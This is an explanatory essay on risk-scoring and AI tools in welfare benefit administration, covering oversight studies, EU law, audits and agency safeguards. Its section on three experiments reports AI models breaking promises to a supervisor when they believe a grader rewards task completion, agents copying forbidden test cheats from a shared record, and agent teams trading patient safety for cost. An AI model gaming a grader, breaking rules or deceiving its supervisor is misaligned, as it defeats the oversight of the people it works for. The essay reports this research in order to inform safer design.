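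In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment (605 people), participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second (904 people) had the same result, but also varied the teachers' ethnic background. In that experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

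The third experiment involved 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither bias. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefit scandal, then very recent, had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but if so, the effect could fade. The lack of automation bias shows only that people trusted the algorithm no more than an expert, and they could still have trusted both too much.

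The two biases call for different remedies. Training staff to be sceptical of computers would not stop selective adherence, which can create a disparity even when a model treats everyone alike. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and officials clear 50 people in one group but only 30 in the other. The model's mistakes then harm 50 people in the first group and 70 in the second. Hiding names and birthplaces from officials might help more than a warning about algorithms.

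Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a larger test of human oversight for the European Commission, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so relying on them to reject bad advice did not help. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025).

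None of these participants were checking benefit claims, and a caseworker with a full file and time to phone the claimant might do better. Real decisions can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's finding that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits.

Agencies could measure whether their own reviewers help, but would need to choose the measure carefully. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which compares six American systems, judges whether oversight is real by how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. A reviewer who never rejects anything is probably a rubber stamp, but a higher rejection rate is not necessarily better. For example, two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations to stop a benefit, of which 300 are wrong:

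| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 180 | 60 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 120 | 240 |

A careless reviewer does no better than someone who rejects cases at random at the same rate. To find out whether a reviewer does better than that, the agency would have to reinvestigate a random sample of accepted and rejected cases.

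### Does human oversight legitimize bad tools?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized officials' discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London believed that matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention.

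Green's second objection is that if the reviewer is ineffective, requiring human review makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets the agency or its supplier blame the official who signed the decision. Green therefore proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the tool without democratic approval.

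Not all the evidence supports Green. As Green acknowledges, an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The comparison with staff working without a model also matters, since Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased before they had one.

Other papers try to make oversight work rather than replace it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and treats this as a problem of institutional design. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes taking part in every decision from supervising a system and stepping in when necessary. It argues that a supervisor who actually monitors the system can protect people better than an official who approves each case with little scrutiny.

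A caseworker who knows a claim has a high risk score may expect to find something wrong, so the UK's Department for Work and Pensions doesn't tell caseworkers whether a referral came from its model. But someone who never sees the scores cannot notice when the model keeps selecting the wrong people. An agency could hide the scores from caseworkers and give another team the scores, the outcomes and the authority to stop the model.

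Green's second objection is convincing for the systems in this history. Dutch officials decided every case that the childcare model selected, but they applied the all-or-nothing rule. Green's remedy is less certain to work. The Dutch parliament approved SyRI's law without debate, so democratic approval helps only if someone reads the justification critically.

### Automated decisions in European data protection law

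The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A government may allow such decisions by law, but people must then be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for agencies to avoid these restrictions by having an official sign every decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Lenders made the final decisions, but the Court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

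The ruling intensified a Dutch debate over whether risk selection needs its own legal basis. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh et al., 2025) sets out the arguments. In 2024 the state's lawyer advised that some risk selection might count as an automated decision. Dutch law has a general exception for automated decisions in public tasks, but it does not cover profiling, so these tools would then need specific legislation.

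In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that they do not need it if the agency uses the selection only to decide whom to check, and meets five conditions:

- It has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination, using validated statistical research.
- It regularly checks whether the selection discriminates in practice.
- Legal effects follow only after meaningful intervention by someone who understands how the tool works.
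- Selection does not automatically have other significant effects, such as repeated demands for documents.
- The person can find out why the tool selected them, at the latest when they receive the decision.

The legal scholar Çapkurt argues that these safeguards are sensible but do not determine whether something is an automated decision. If an agency investigates someone only because of a score, Çapkurt says, the selection may already be an automated decision. Zwenne, Voorn and Zamani also think case law best supports treating the selection as a decision when it significantly affects the person. The authority replied that a case about income tax had prompted its guidance, which was meant to be wider than an interpretation of this one article of the GDPR. The government accepted the authority's advice.

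The critics are probably right that some benefit checks have no significant effect on the person checked. If an official looks at a tax return and finds nothing wrong, the taxpayer may never notice. But new applicants whom the Dutch childcare model selected received no money until the check was over. That delay significantly affects a parent with a childcare bill to pay, even if an official later approves the claim.

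A specific law would give parliament and the courts something to review, but it would not guarantee a sound tool, as SyRI showed.

### The AI Act and the tools it leaves out

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that it lists as "high-risk", including public authorities' use of AI to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell (2026) in *Applied and Filtered*. The duties described below therefore do not yet protect benefit claimants. Systems that public authorities already use have until 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

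Several of the tools in this history would fall outside the high-risk rules:

| Tool | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Trained models that score benefit claims, as in Rotterdam and Amsterdam | High-risk if the agency uses them to assess eligibility or to reduce or reclaim benefits |
| Points lists written entirely by officials, as in SyRI's published indicators | Outside, because the software only applies rules that people wrote |
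| Fixed calculations, such as averaging income or adding up deposits | Outside, for the same reason |
| Models that only select tax returns for an administrative audit | Outside the category for benefits |

It is unclear whether the Act's high-risk list covers models that only choose which existing claims to check. An agency could argue that it does not, because choosing claims to check is different from assessing eligibility. This argument would be weak for Smart Check, which screened new applications, but stronger for a model that selects people for routine reviews. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, as most of these models do. Its exception for detecting financial fraud does not help benefit agencies, because it applies only to the rules on credit scoring.

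The EU AI Act leaves a large gap for simple tools. Most of the Dutch public bodies that Drouen and colleagues consulted said they did not use AI for risk selection, and many described their tools as "simple" decision trees. They are probably right about trees that officials wrote, but a tree that an algorithm learned from past cases can count as AI, however simple it looks. Robodebt, one of the most harmful systems in this history, would have been exempt from the Act even in an EU country, although the GDPR would still have applied to its automatic debts.

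For high-risk systems, the Act requires human overseers to be able to understand the system's limits, remain alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that an agency must also give them training and authority. It notes that the Act's requirement is that a person be able to override the system, which a regulator cannot easily verify. An agency could test this by giving reviewers some cases with known mistakes and counting how many they catch.

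Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that technical standards under the Act should reflect current research on how people use AI. They want both the supplier and the agency to be accountable. The standards should also cover selective adherence, which the Act does not mention.

Another provision, which bears more directly on proxy objectives, requires suppliers of trained high-risk systems to state what they assume the training data are supposed to measure. For Rotterdam's model, an honest statement would have been "any correction to a benefit", which would have made it harder to call the result a fraud score.

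The Act does little to help people prove their case in court. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased problems of evidence, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025.

### Impact assessments, explanations and the algorithm register

The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, and the AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. The Dutch tax authority launched its childcare model without any such assessment. An assessment might have revealed the use of citizenship, but probably not the all-or-nothing rule, which was not part of the model.

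The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency found that assessors often seemed to consider only privacy and discrimination, and seldom asked systematically about access to legal remedies, according to PONT Data & Privacy (2025). Asking about remedies might have revealed that parents could not win an objection under the all-or-nothing rule, or that Michigan's notices made it hard to appeal in time.

Drouen and colleagues provide the best evidence of how Dutch agencies apply these safeguards. They surveyed members of a network of public service providers and held discussions with 11 of them. Most of the 11 carried out data protection assessments, but most did not routinely check for discriminatory outcomes. The researchers could not establish whether the tools were based on validated research. They relied on what the organizations told them and did not examine the tools in use, so actual practice could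 be worse.

One organization said it wanted a hit rate of no more than 50%, because a higher one might mean that it was looking too narrowly at certain groups. The concern is reasonable, but the target is another poor proxy, because a model could have a hit rate of 40% and still wrongly flag only members of one group.

Explanations are also uncommon. All but one of the organizations struggled with whether and how to tell people about risk selection, and their decisions did not mention it. Some worried that people would learn how to avoid checks. Under the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about its logic. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this information must explain intelligibly how the system used their data, and that providing only a formula is not enough.

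A clear explanation helps only if the person can act on it. Dutch parents who fully understood the all-or-nothing rule would still have had their objections rejected.

The public Dutch Algorithm Register is meant to let outsiders see which algorithms the government uses. Some organizations told Drouen and colleagues that few citizens benefit from it and that it creates extra paperwork. But journalists and researchers can use it on citizens' behalf. The Smart Check entry, for example, gave them a record of what Amsterdam expected before the pilot. That entry also shows the register's main weakness, which is that an agency can describe the results it hopes for without publishing the actual results.

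A register can also list only the tools that agencies know about. Of the 50 organizations that answered when the researchers asked whether they used automated risk selection, 22% said yes, 68% said no, and 10% did not know.

### What an auditor needs to find a bad proxy

An auditor with access to a model's code can find a suspicious input, such as the age of a citizen service number, and can change one trait at a time to see how the score changes, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's model. The training code may also show which label the model was trained to predict, but it cannot show how often people with that label had committed fraud.

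At the invented agency from the start of this history, an auditor with the code might discover that the label was "correction made", but would need the outcomes of the checks to see that only 25% of flags, not 65%, had led to a finding of fraud. An auditor reading Robodebt's code would have found little more than a division by 26. The evidence of harm was the debts that fell to zero when someone looked at the payslips.

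To find such problems, an auditor needs:

- the outcomes of identical checks on a random sample of claims, including ones that the model did not flag
- separate records of deliberate deception, claimants' errors, the agency's own errors and claims with nothing wrong
- the results of later objections, appeals and reviews
- enough information about claimants to compare groups, such as their sex and nationality.

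Galdón-Clavell's audit of a public employment service in Barcelona shows that an auditor can find disparities without seeing the code. The service used a commercial platform to find candidates for employers, and the supplier would not reveal how the matching worked. Using about 497,000 records, the audit found that overall results for women and men were almost equal, but women were less likely to be shortlisted for jobs with mid-range salaries. It also found no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

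The audit could not establish whether these differences were justified, because it had no data on candidates' qualifications and the service did not systematically record what happened after it sent employers a shortlist. The supplier's code would have helped explain who appeared in the search results, but it would not have provided the missing outcome data.

Auditors also need detailed enough data to judge whether a model is fair. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor received either summary statistics or individual records, with or without the model's outputs. Removing or altering details in the individual records to protect privacy could make the auditor's conclusions about fairness unreliable.

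Small samples cause a similar problem. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of the honest claimants in a minority group. With a random sample of 50 of them, an auditor could estimate that rate only to within about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 5,000, the margin would be about one point. An agency that releases a few hundred records may therefore seem cooperative without giving the auditor enough data to find a serious disparity.

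Accurate counts can sometimes be more useful than altered individual records. The agency could use a random sample to estimate how many honest and dishonest claimants in each group it had flagged and how many it had not, and publish those estimates. Auditors would still need to inspect some files, because these counts depend on officials' judgements about who was honest.

Some of the Dutch organizations said data protection law made it difficult to use sensitive data to test for bias. The AI Act allows suppliers of high-risk systems to do so under strict conditions when there is no other effective way. This permission does not cover a points list written by officials, because the Act does not treat such a list as AI.

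## What changes when agencies use more capable AI

In most of the systems described so far, software ranked claims or did arithmetic, and staff read any evidence. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read and write, now do some of that reading. Benefit agencies use them mainly to sort post, interpret what claimants write and draft decisions for an official to approve. An AI agent also carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching records and then writing a letter.

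### Reading letters and drafting rulings

Britain's benefits department, DWP, uses a language model to read letters that are not on its own forms. The model flags letters that suggest the writer is vulnerable, such as those that mention suicide, and gives a reason for each one, according to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. A companion tool sorts letters by theme to route them to the right team. The volume is about 22,000 letters a day, some of them handwritten, according to DWP slides. DWP uses the scanner to find people who need help, so using a language model need not make an agency more suspicious.

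Another DWP tool handles claims for Employment and Support Allowance, which supports people whose health limits their work. Claimants describe their conditions in their own words, and the software matches each description to an official list. By DWP's count, the first version processed 735,000 cases and saved 40,000 hours, or about three minutes a case. But according to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*, only 35% of its matches were correct, because it compared spellings rather than meaning, and staff had to fix the rest. With a language model, the share of correct matches rose to 87%.

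Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* objects that the 87% comes from only 360 cases. If DWP picked them at random, the true rate is within about 3.5 percentage points of that figure, so the improvement is real. But 360 cases are too few to show how the tool handles rare conditions. The better tool may also be harder to supervise, because someone who learns to distrust the software when correcting two matches in three may stop checking when only one in eight needs correcting.

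DWP may expand its use of AI. In May 2026, a proposal for an assistant to help its caseworkers make benefit decisions won a civil service competition and £50,000 of technical support, as Horton (2026) reports in *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*. DWP has been slow to describe the tools it already has. It refused a request for records about them on the ground that it intended to publish the records later, and the information regulator rejected that ground in September 2025, according to the ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025).

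Nevada uses a language model closer to the final decision. When someone appeals a denial of unemployment benefits, a Google system reads the hearing transcript and drafts the ruling. It first retrieves relevant passages from state law and earlier appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. An official must verify the result. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the launch, and Carson Now puts the total cost at $2.6 million.

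*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reports that the state expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. A transcript of an hour of speech has about 9,000 words and takes more than half an hour to read. If the five minutes include the official's check, the official has time to read the draft ruling but not the hearing transcript. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, adds that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that the state is using the tool.

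### The American drive to pool data

On 16 March 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a task force against fraud in federal benefit programmes, led by the vice president. The order, *Establishing the Task Force To Eliminate Fraud* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to share more data and strengthen checks before payment, and asks them to find ways to withhold federal money from states with inadequate controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud* (2026) lists a March 2025 order against "information silos" among earlier measures.

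Much of the checking runs through Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that compares payments and recipients with data on deaths, ineligible organizations and invalid bank accounts. Miskell (2026), a Treasury official, told Congress that only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps to use it fully in fiscal year 2024. *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026) reports that 99% had access two years later. The number of records screened rose from 641 million to 2.3 billion in one year.

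Other parts of the government are adding machine learning. The watchdog for pandemic spending has built a fraud-prevention system trained on millions of past payments, as Heckman (2026) describes in *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine*. The Treasury wants to replace each agency's defences with one government-wide service, according to GovCIO Media's *Treasury Expands Data Analytics to Combat Fraud, Improper Payments*.

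Supporters have a strong case. Criminals took more than $100 billion from unemployment insurance alone during the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395* (2026), and programmes that let applicants vouch for themselves made this easier. Criminals are also turning to AI, as an official at the Social Security inspector's office warned in Graham's *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (2026). Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, wants compatible data across permanent and emergency programmes, citing a pandemic unemployment scheme in which 36% of spending was improper. Checks before payment can also spare honest people a debt years later.

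The Congressional Research Service agrees that such checks might reduce losses, but doubts that wider access to Do Not Pay will achieve everything its proponents expect. Data quality is one obstacle. In *Federal Data* (2026), GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found flaws in the nine eligibility sources it reviewed as a group and warned that these flaws would make AI harder to use. GAO also matched 2,074 awards to a list of excluded recipients, but cautioned that a match alone did not show that an award was improper.

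The Treasury's first results come from screening 1.1 billion payments. It returned about 13,500 of them (roughly one in 81,000), worth $175 million, because the recipients were recorded as dead. This check has a good basis because a death record is much closer to what the agency needs to know than an averaged income is. The announcement doesn't include the number of living people wrongly recorded as dead, but they would usually notice a missing payment and know what to dispute.

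### The argument for greater danger

More capable AI could still make the failures in this history worse. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agency pursues what it can measure.
2. A more capable system pursues that measure more effectively.
3. Where the measure and the goal differ, claimants bear the loss.
4. Claimants are often the only people who can see the loss, and their complaints arrive late or never.

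If all four hold, harm can grow while the reported figures improve. This can happen even if the AI has no aims of its own, because a system that does exactly what the agency asks will do damage if the agency asks for the wrong thing.

The American order shows how readily governments turn to measures, giving agencies 90 days to submit a "measurable implementation plan". Among its evidence of "staggering fraud and waste", it cites an estimate that nearly 9% of Minnesota's food stamp spending is "in error", although an error rate does not measure how many people lied. According to FedScoop, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, uses about 250 fraud models a day and reports a return of $14 for every dollar spent. Those models mostly concern doctors and companies, but a benefit office that targeted the same return would have a strong incentive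 to look for large, easy corrections.

More capable AI could also improve what an agency measures. If software can read whole case files cheaply, the agency can record why each payment was wrong instead of counting all corrections the same way. Intent will often remain uncertain, because a forgotten payslip and a hidden one leave the same gap in the file, but the agency could at least stop reporting its own mistakes as claimants' mistakes.

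### Better reading under a good rule and a bad one

The best objection to the argument is that many past harms came from crude tools. Robodebt averaged annual income partly because finding the real fortnightly figures took staff time. A model that reads every payslip could remove that reason for averaging. For the woman in the earlier Robodebt example, it would find that she had earned nothing while on benefit and owed no debt. The department would still have to obtain the payslips, or demand payroll records if she no longer had the payslips.

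The same ability would have made the Dutch childcare scandal worse. A model that read every contract and bank statement would have found every missing signature and every unpaid €300, and under the all-or-nothing rule the agency would have demanded repayment of a year's benefit for each one. Staff shortages protected some families by limiting how many files the agency could check.

Agencies also check more claims when each check costs less. Suppose an agency's staff check 10,000 claims a year and wrongly cut the benefit in 2% of them. A language model makes this mistake half as often, and costs so little that the agency checks a million claims a year. Wrong cuts then rise from 200 to 10,000 a year, and if one in ten people affected complains, complaints rise from 20 to 1,000.

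| | Staff | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Benefits wrongly cut | 200 | 10,000 |
| Complaints | 20 | 1,000 |
| Complaints per 1,000 checks | 2 | 1 |
| People wrongly cut who do not complain | 180 | 9,000 |

The agency now makes a hundred times as many checks. Accuracy has improved and the complaint rate has halved, but fifty times as many people have lost money they were entitled to. The error rate would have to fall to one-hundredth of its old level to keep the number of wrong cuts the same. The extra checks may still be worthwhile if they stop serious fraud or find people who are underpaid, but the agency cannot judge that from its accuracy rate.

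Taxpayers as well as claimants lose money when a system flags form errors instead of fraud, because they keep paying the fraudsters it misses. Governments can also have to pay large sums in compensation, as the Netherlands and Australia did. These costs come years later, while a family whose benefit stops still has to pay rent that month.

### Three experiments on how AI pursues a measure

Three studies from 2026 bear on whether capable systems pursue a measure at the expense of its purpose. None of them involved benefit claims.

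In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to score higher. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this teaches a model to satisfy the grader rather than the people it works for. The two aims are usually impossible to tell apart, because a grader normally rewards what the developers want.

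The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For another copy, they swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

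| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise less often in the second column of results than in the first, whereas it would have broken it more often if it had followed the leadership. The researchers also compared harmless choices of coding style in a wider set of 14 programming tests. The grader's influence again grew on average during training, though the trend was weak or uncertain in some tests. All the o3 versions came from one training run, without safety training.

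An agency that buys a finished model does not control that training, and the model is not graded on the agency's hit rate. The finding would matter most if an agency or supplier trained the model further on a measure such as corrections made. The finding also suggests caution about tests. A model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty may behave differently when it expects a reward for closing cases.

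Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating among groups of AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. One OpenAI model broke this rule in 7% of cases when working alone. When agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work and saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated.

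Correcting the record helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Even a rejected cheat showed them a method that passed the test.

One exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Another was in networks of 256 agents, where cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next one. The choice of model and the way agents share their work therefore greatly affect whether agents cheat.

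The shared record resembles the library of past decisions that Nevada's system uses. If the library contains rulings based on a bad method, such as averaging wages, a model may repeat the method because officials once approved it. The comparison is loose because Vaid's agents were copying a forbidden trick to pass a test, but it gives an agency a reason to remove overturned rulings rather than just mark them.

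The experiment by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, most closely resembles the conflicts in a benefit office. AI agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

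A single agent tended to protect patients, while a team of nine agents using the same model (one manager and eight programmers) gave more weight to cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. Team members tested the finished system less often and were less likely to fix a problem outside their own task. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

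Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a named agent responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any part of it. The size of the problem varied. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the Mythos Preview team did only 3 points worse than the single agent. All the models came from Anthropic.

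As in the Dutch ministries, each agent completed its own part and nobody was responsible for the result. But benefit work differs from all three experiments. A programming test gives a result in seconds, while an appeal can take months. Real claims involve missing documents, contested rules and people who can answer questions. Deployed models have also had safety training, unlike the o3 versions. The studies show that capable models can optimise a measure at the expense of its purpose, and that oversight designed for one agent can fail with a team of agents, but not how often this would happen in a benefit office.

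The agents in Srinivasan's experiment could measure both the missed patients and the cost. A benefit agency usually counts the money it saves but not the entitled people it turns away, so the pull towards savings could be stronger there.

### Will claimants be easier to hear?

AI may weaken the claim that complaints never arrive. A parent who receives an official letter can ask a chatbot to explain it and draft an objection. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI causing a surge in applications, complaints or other requests. Some German social courts blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

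This could have helped in the Netherlands, where people objected to only about 6% of the cuts that followed selection by the risk model. More objections would at least have made it harder to treat the problem as a few hundred unusual cases.

A surge can also make an agency listen less. Schmitz and colleagues find that the quickest responses are fees and other obstacles, which often make public services less accessible. Agencies may also come to treat help from AI as suspicious. In November 2026 the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions offered government agencies a way to detect AI agents acting in benefit services and include this in their risk reviews, according to EconoTimes' *LexisNexis Adds AI-Agent Signals to Government Risk Reviews* (2026). This may catch automated fraud, but a disabled claimant might use the same kind of agent to fill in a form.

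A fluent explanation could also deter a valid appeal. Robodebt's letters were confusing, but some people could at least tell that something was wrong. A clear, polite letter that cites the law and sets out a calculation may persuade someone that a false debt is real. An agency could test this by sending different explanations to randomly chosen groups, then fully rechecking a sample of cases from each. If one letter led to fewer appeals but the rechecks found just as many mistakes, that letter would be deterring valid appeals.

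People who never write are the hardest to reach. DWP's scanner can find a person in distress among 22,000 letters, but it cannot find someone who has stopped opening their post. The argument that more capable AI increases the danger is therefore most convincing when an agency adopts a better tool but keeps an old target and an unfair rule, then relies on complaints to reveal mistakes. It is weakest when the agency uses the tool to get better evidence and checks for itself who is losing money.

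### What an agency could do

An agency can look for silent mistakes by fully checking a *random control sample*. The sample should include both claims the system passed and claims it flagged, and the officials checking them should not know which is which. This is the best-tested of the measures here. Researchers have used random samples to detect unequal treatment in Sweden and the United States, and DWP uses one to estimate fraud and error every year. It also takes a lot of staff time. Estimating an error rate of about 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes roughly 4,200 cases. DWP's case reviewers complete about one case a day, so at that pace the sample would occupy 19 people for a year. It would also put thousands of mostly honest claimants through a check, so the agency should keep the check short and pay what it owes to anyone it finds was underpaid.

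*Correcting labels after an appeal* stops a system from learning old mistakes. When a claimant wins, the agency changes the recorded outcome in the training data and removes the overturned decision from any library that a language model draws on. It should do the same when it drops a case before a ruling. This takes little computing, but many agencies would have to connect their appeals records to their models. Vaid's audit experiment is indirect evidence for removing bad examples altogether. The correction covers only people who challenge a decision, so the agency would still need the random sample to find mistakes against everyone else.

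An agency should also follow up people who do not reply, by telephone, through another office or by asking an employer for records. Until then, it should record their cases as unresolved, not as errors or fraud. If it cannot follow up everyone, it can start with a sample. Suppose 1,000 people fail to answer, and staff resolve 100 randomly chosen cases. If 30 of those people are fully entitled, the number fully entitled among all 1,000 is probably between 210 and 390. The work is slow, and staff will not reach everyone. The Dutch and Australian files show how much an agency can miss when a letter goes unanswered, but they do not test whether follow-up works.

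A *limit on recovery before a human finding* would prevent an agency from cutting a benefit, taking a tax refund or adding a penalty until an official has identified the evidence and given the person a chance to respond. DWP has already rolled back a policy of automatically suspending Universal Credit payments, according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. The official must examine the evidence rather than approve the computer's estimate, because many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when an investigator handled the case. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that people under pressure tend to rely on a risk score or look for familiar patterns of fraud.

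Under this limit, some stolen money will be gone before anyone acts. For suspected identity theft, an agency could allow a short pause that ends automatically unless an official finds grounds to extend it.

Before launching a system, an agency can set a rule for when to suspend it. It might check a random sample of 400 benefit cuts each month and suspend the system if 13 or more were wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, chance alone would trigger the rule in about 6% of months. At an error rate of 5%, the rule would suspend the system in about 96% of months. Each false alarm would interrupt useful checks, so the agency would need enough staff to take over those checks.

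Conditions set in advance can work. Amsterdam ended its pilot when it could not show that the model met the ones it had set. The agency should give the power to stop the system to one named person who does not work for the unit that has to meet the savings target.
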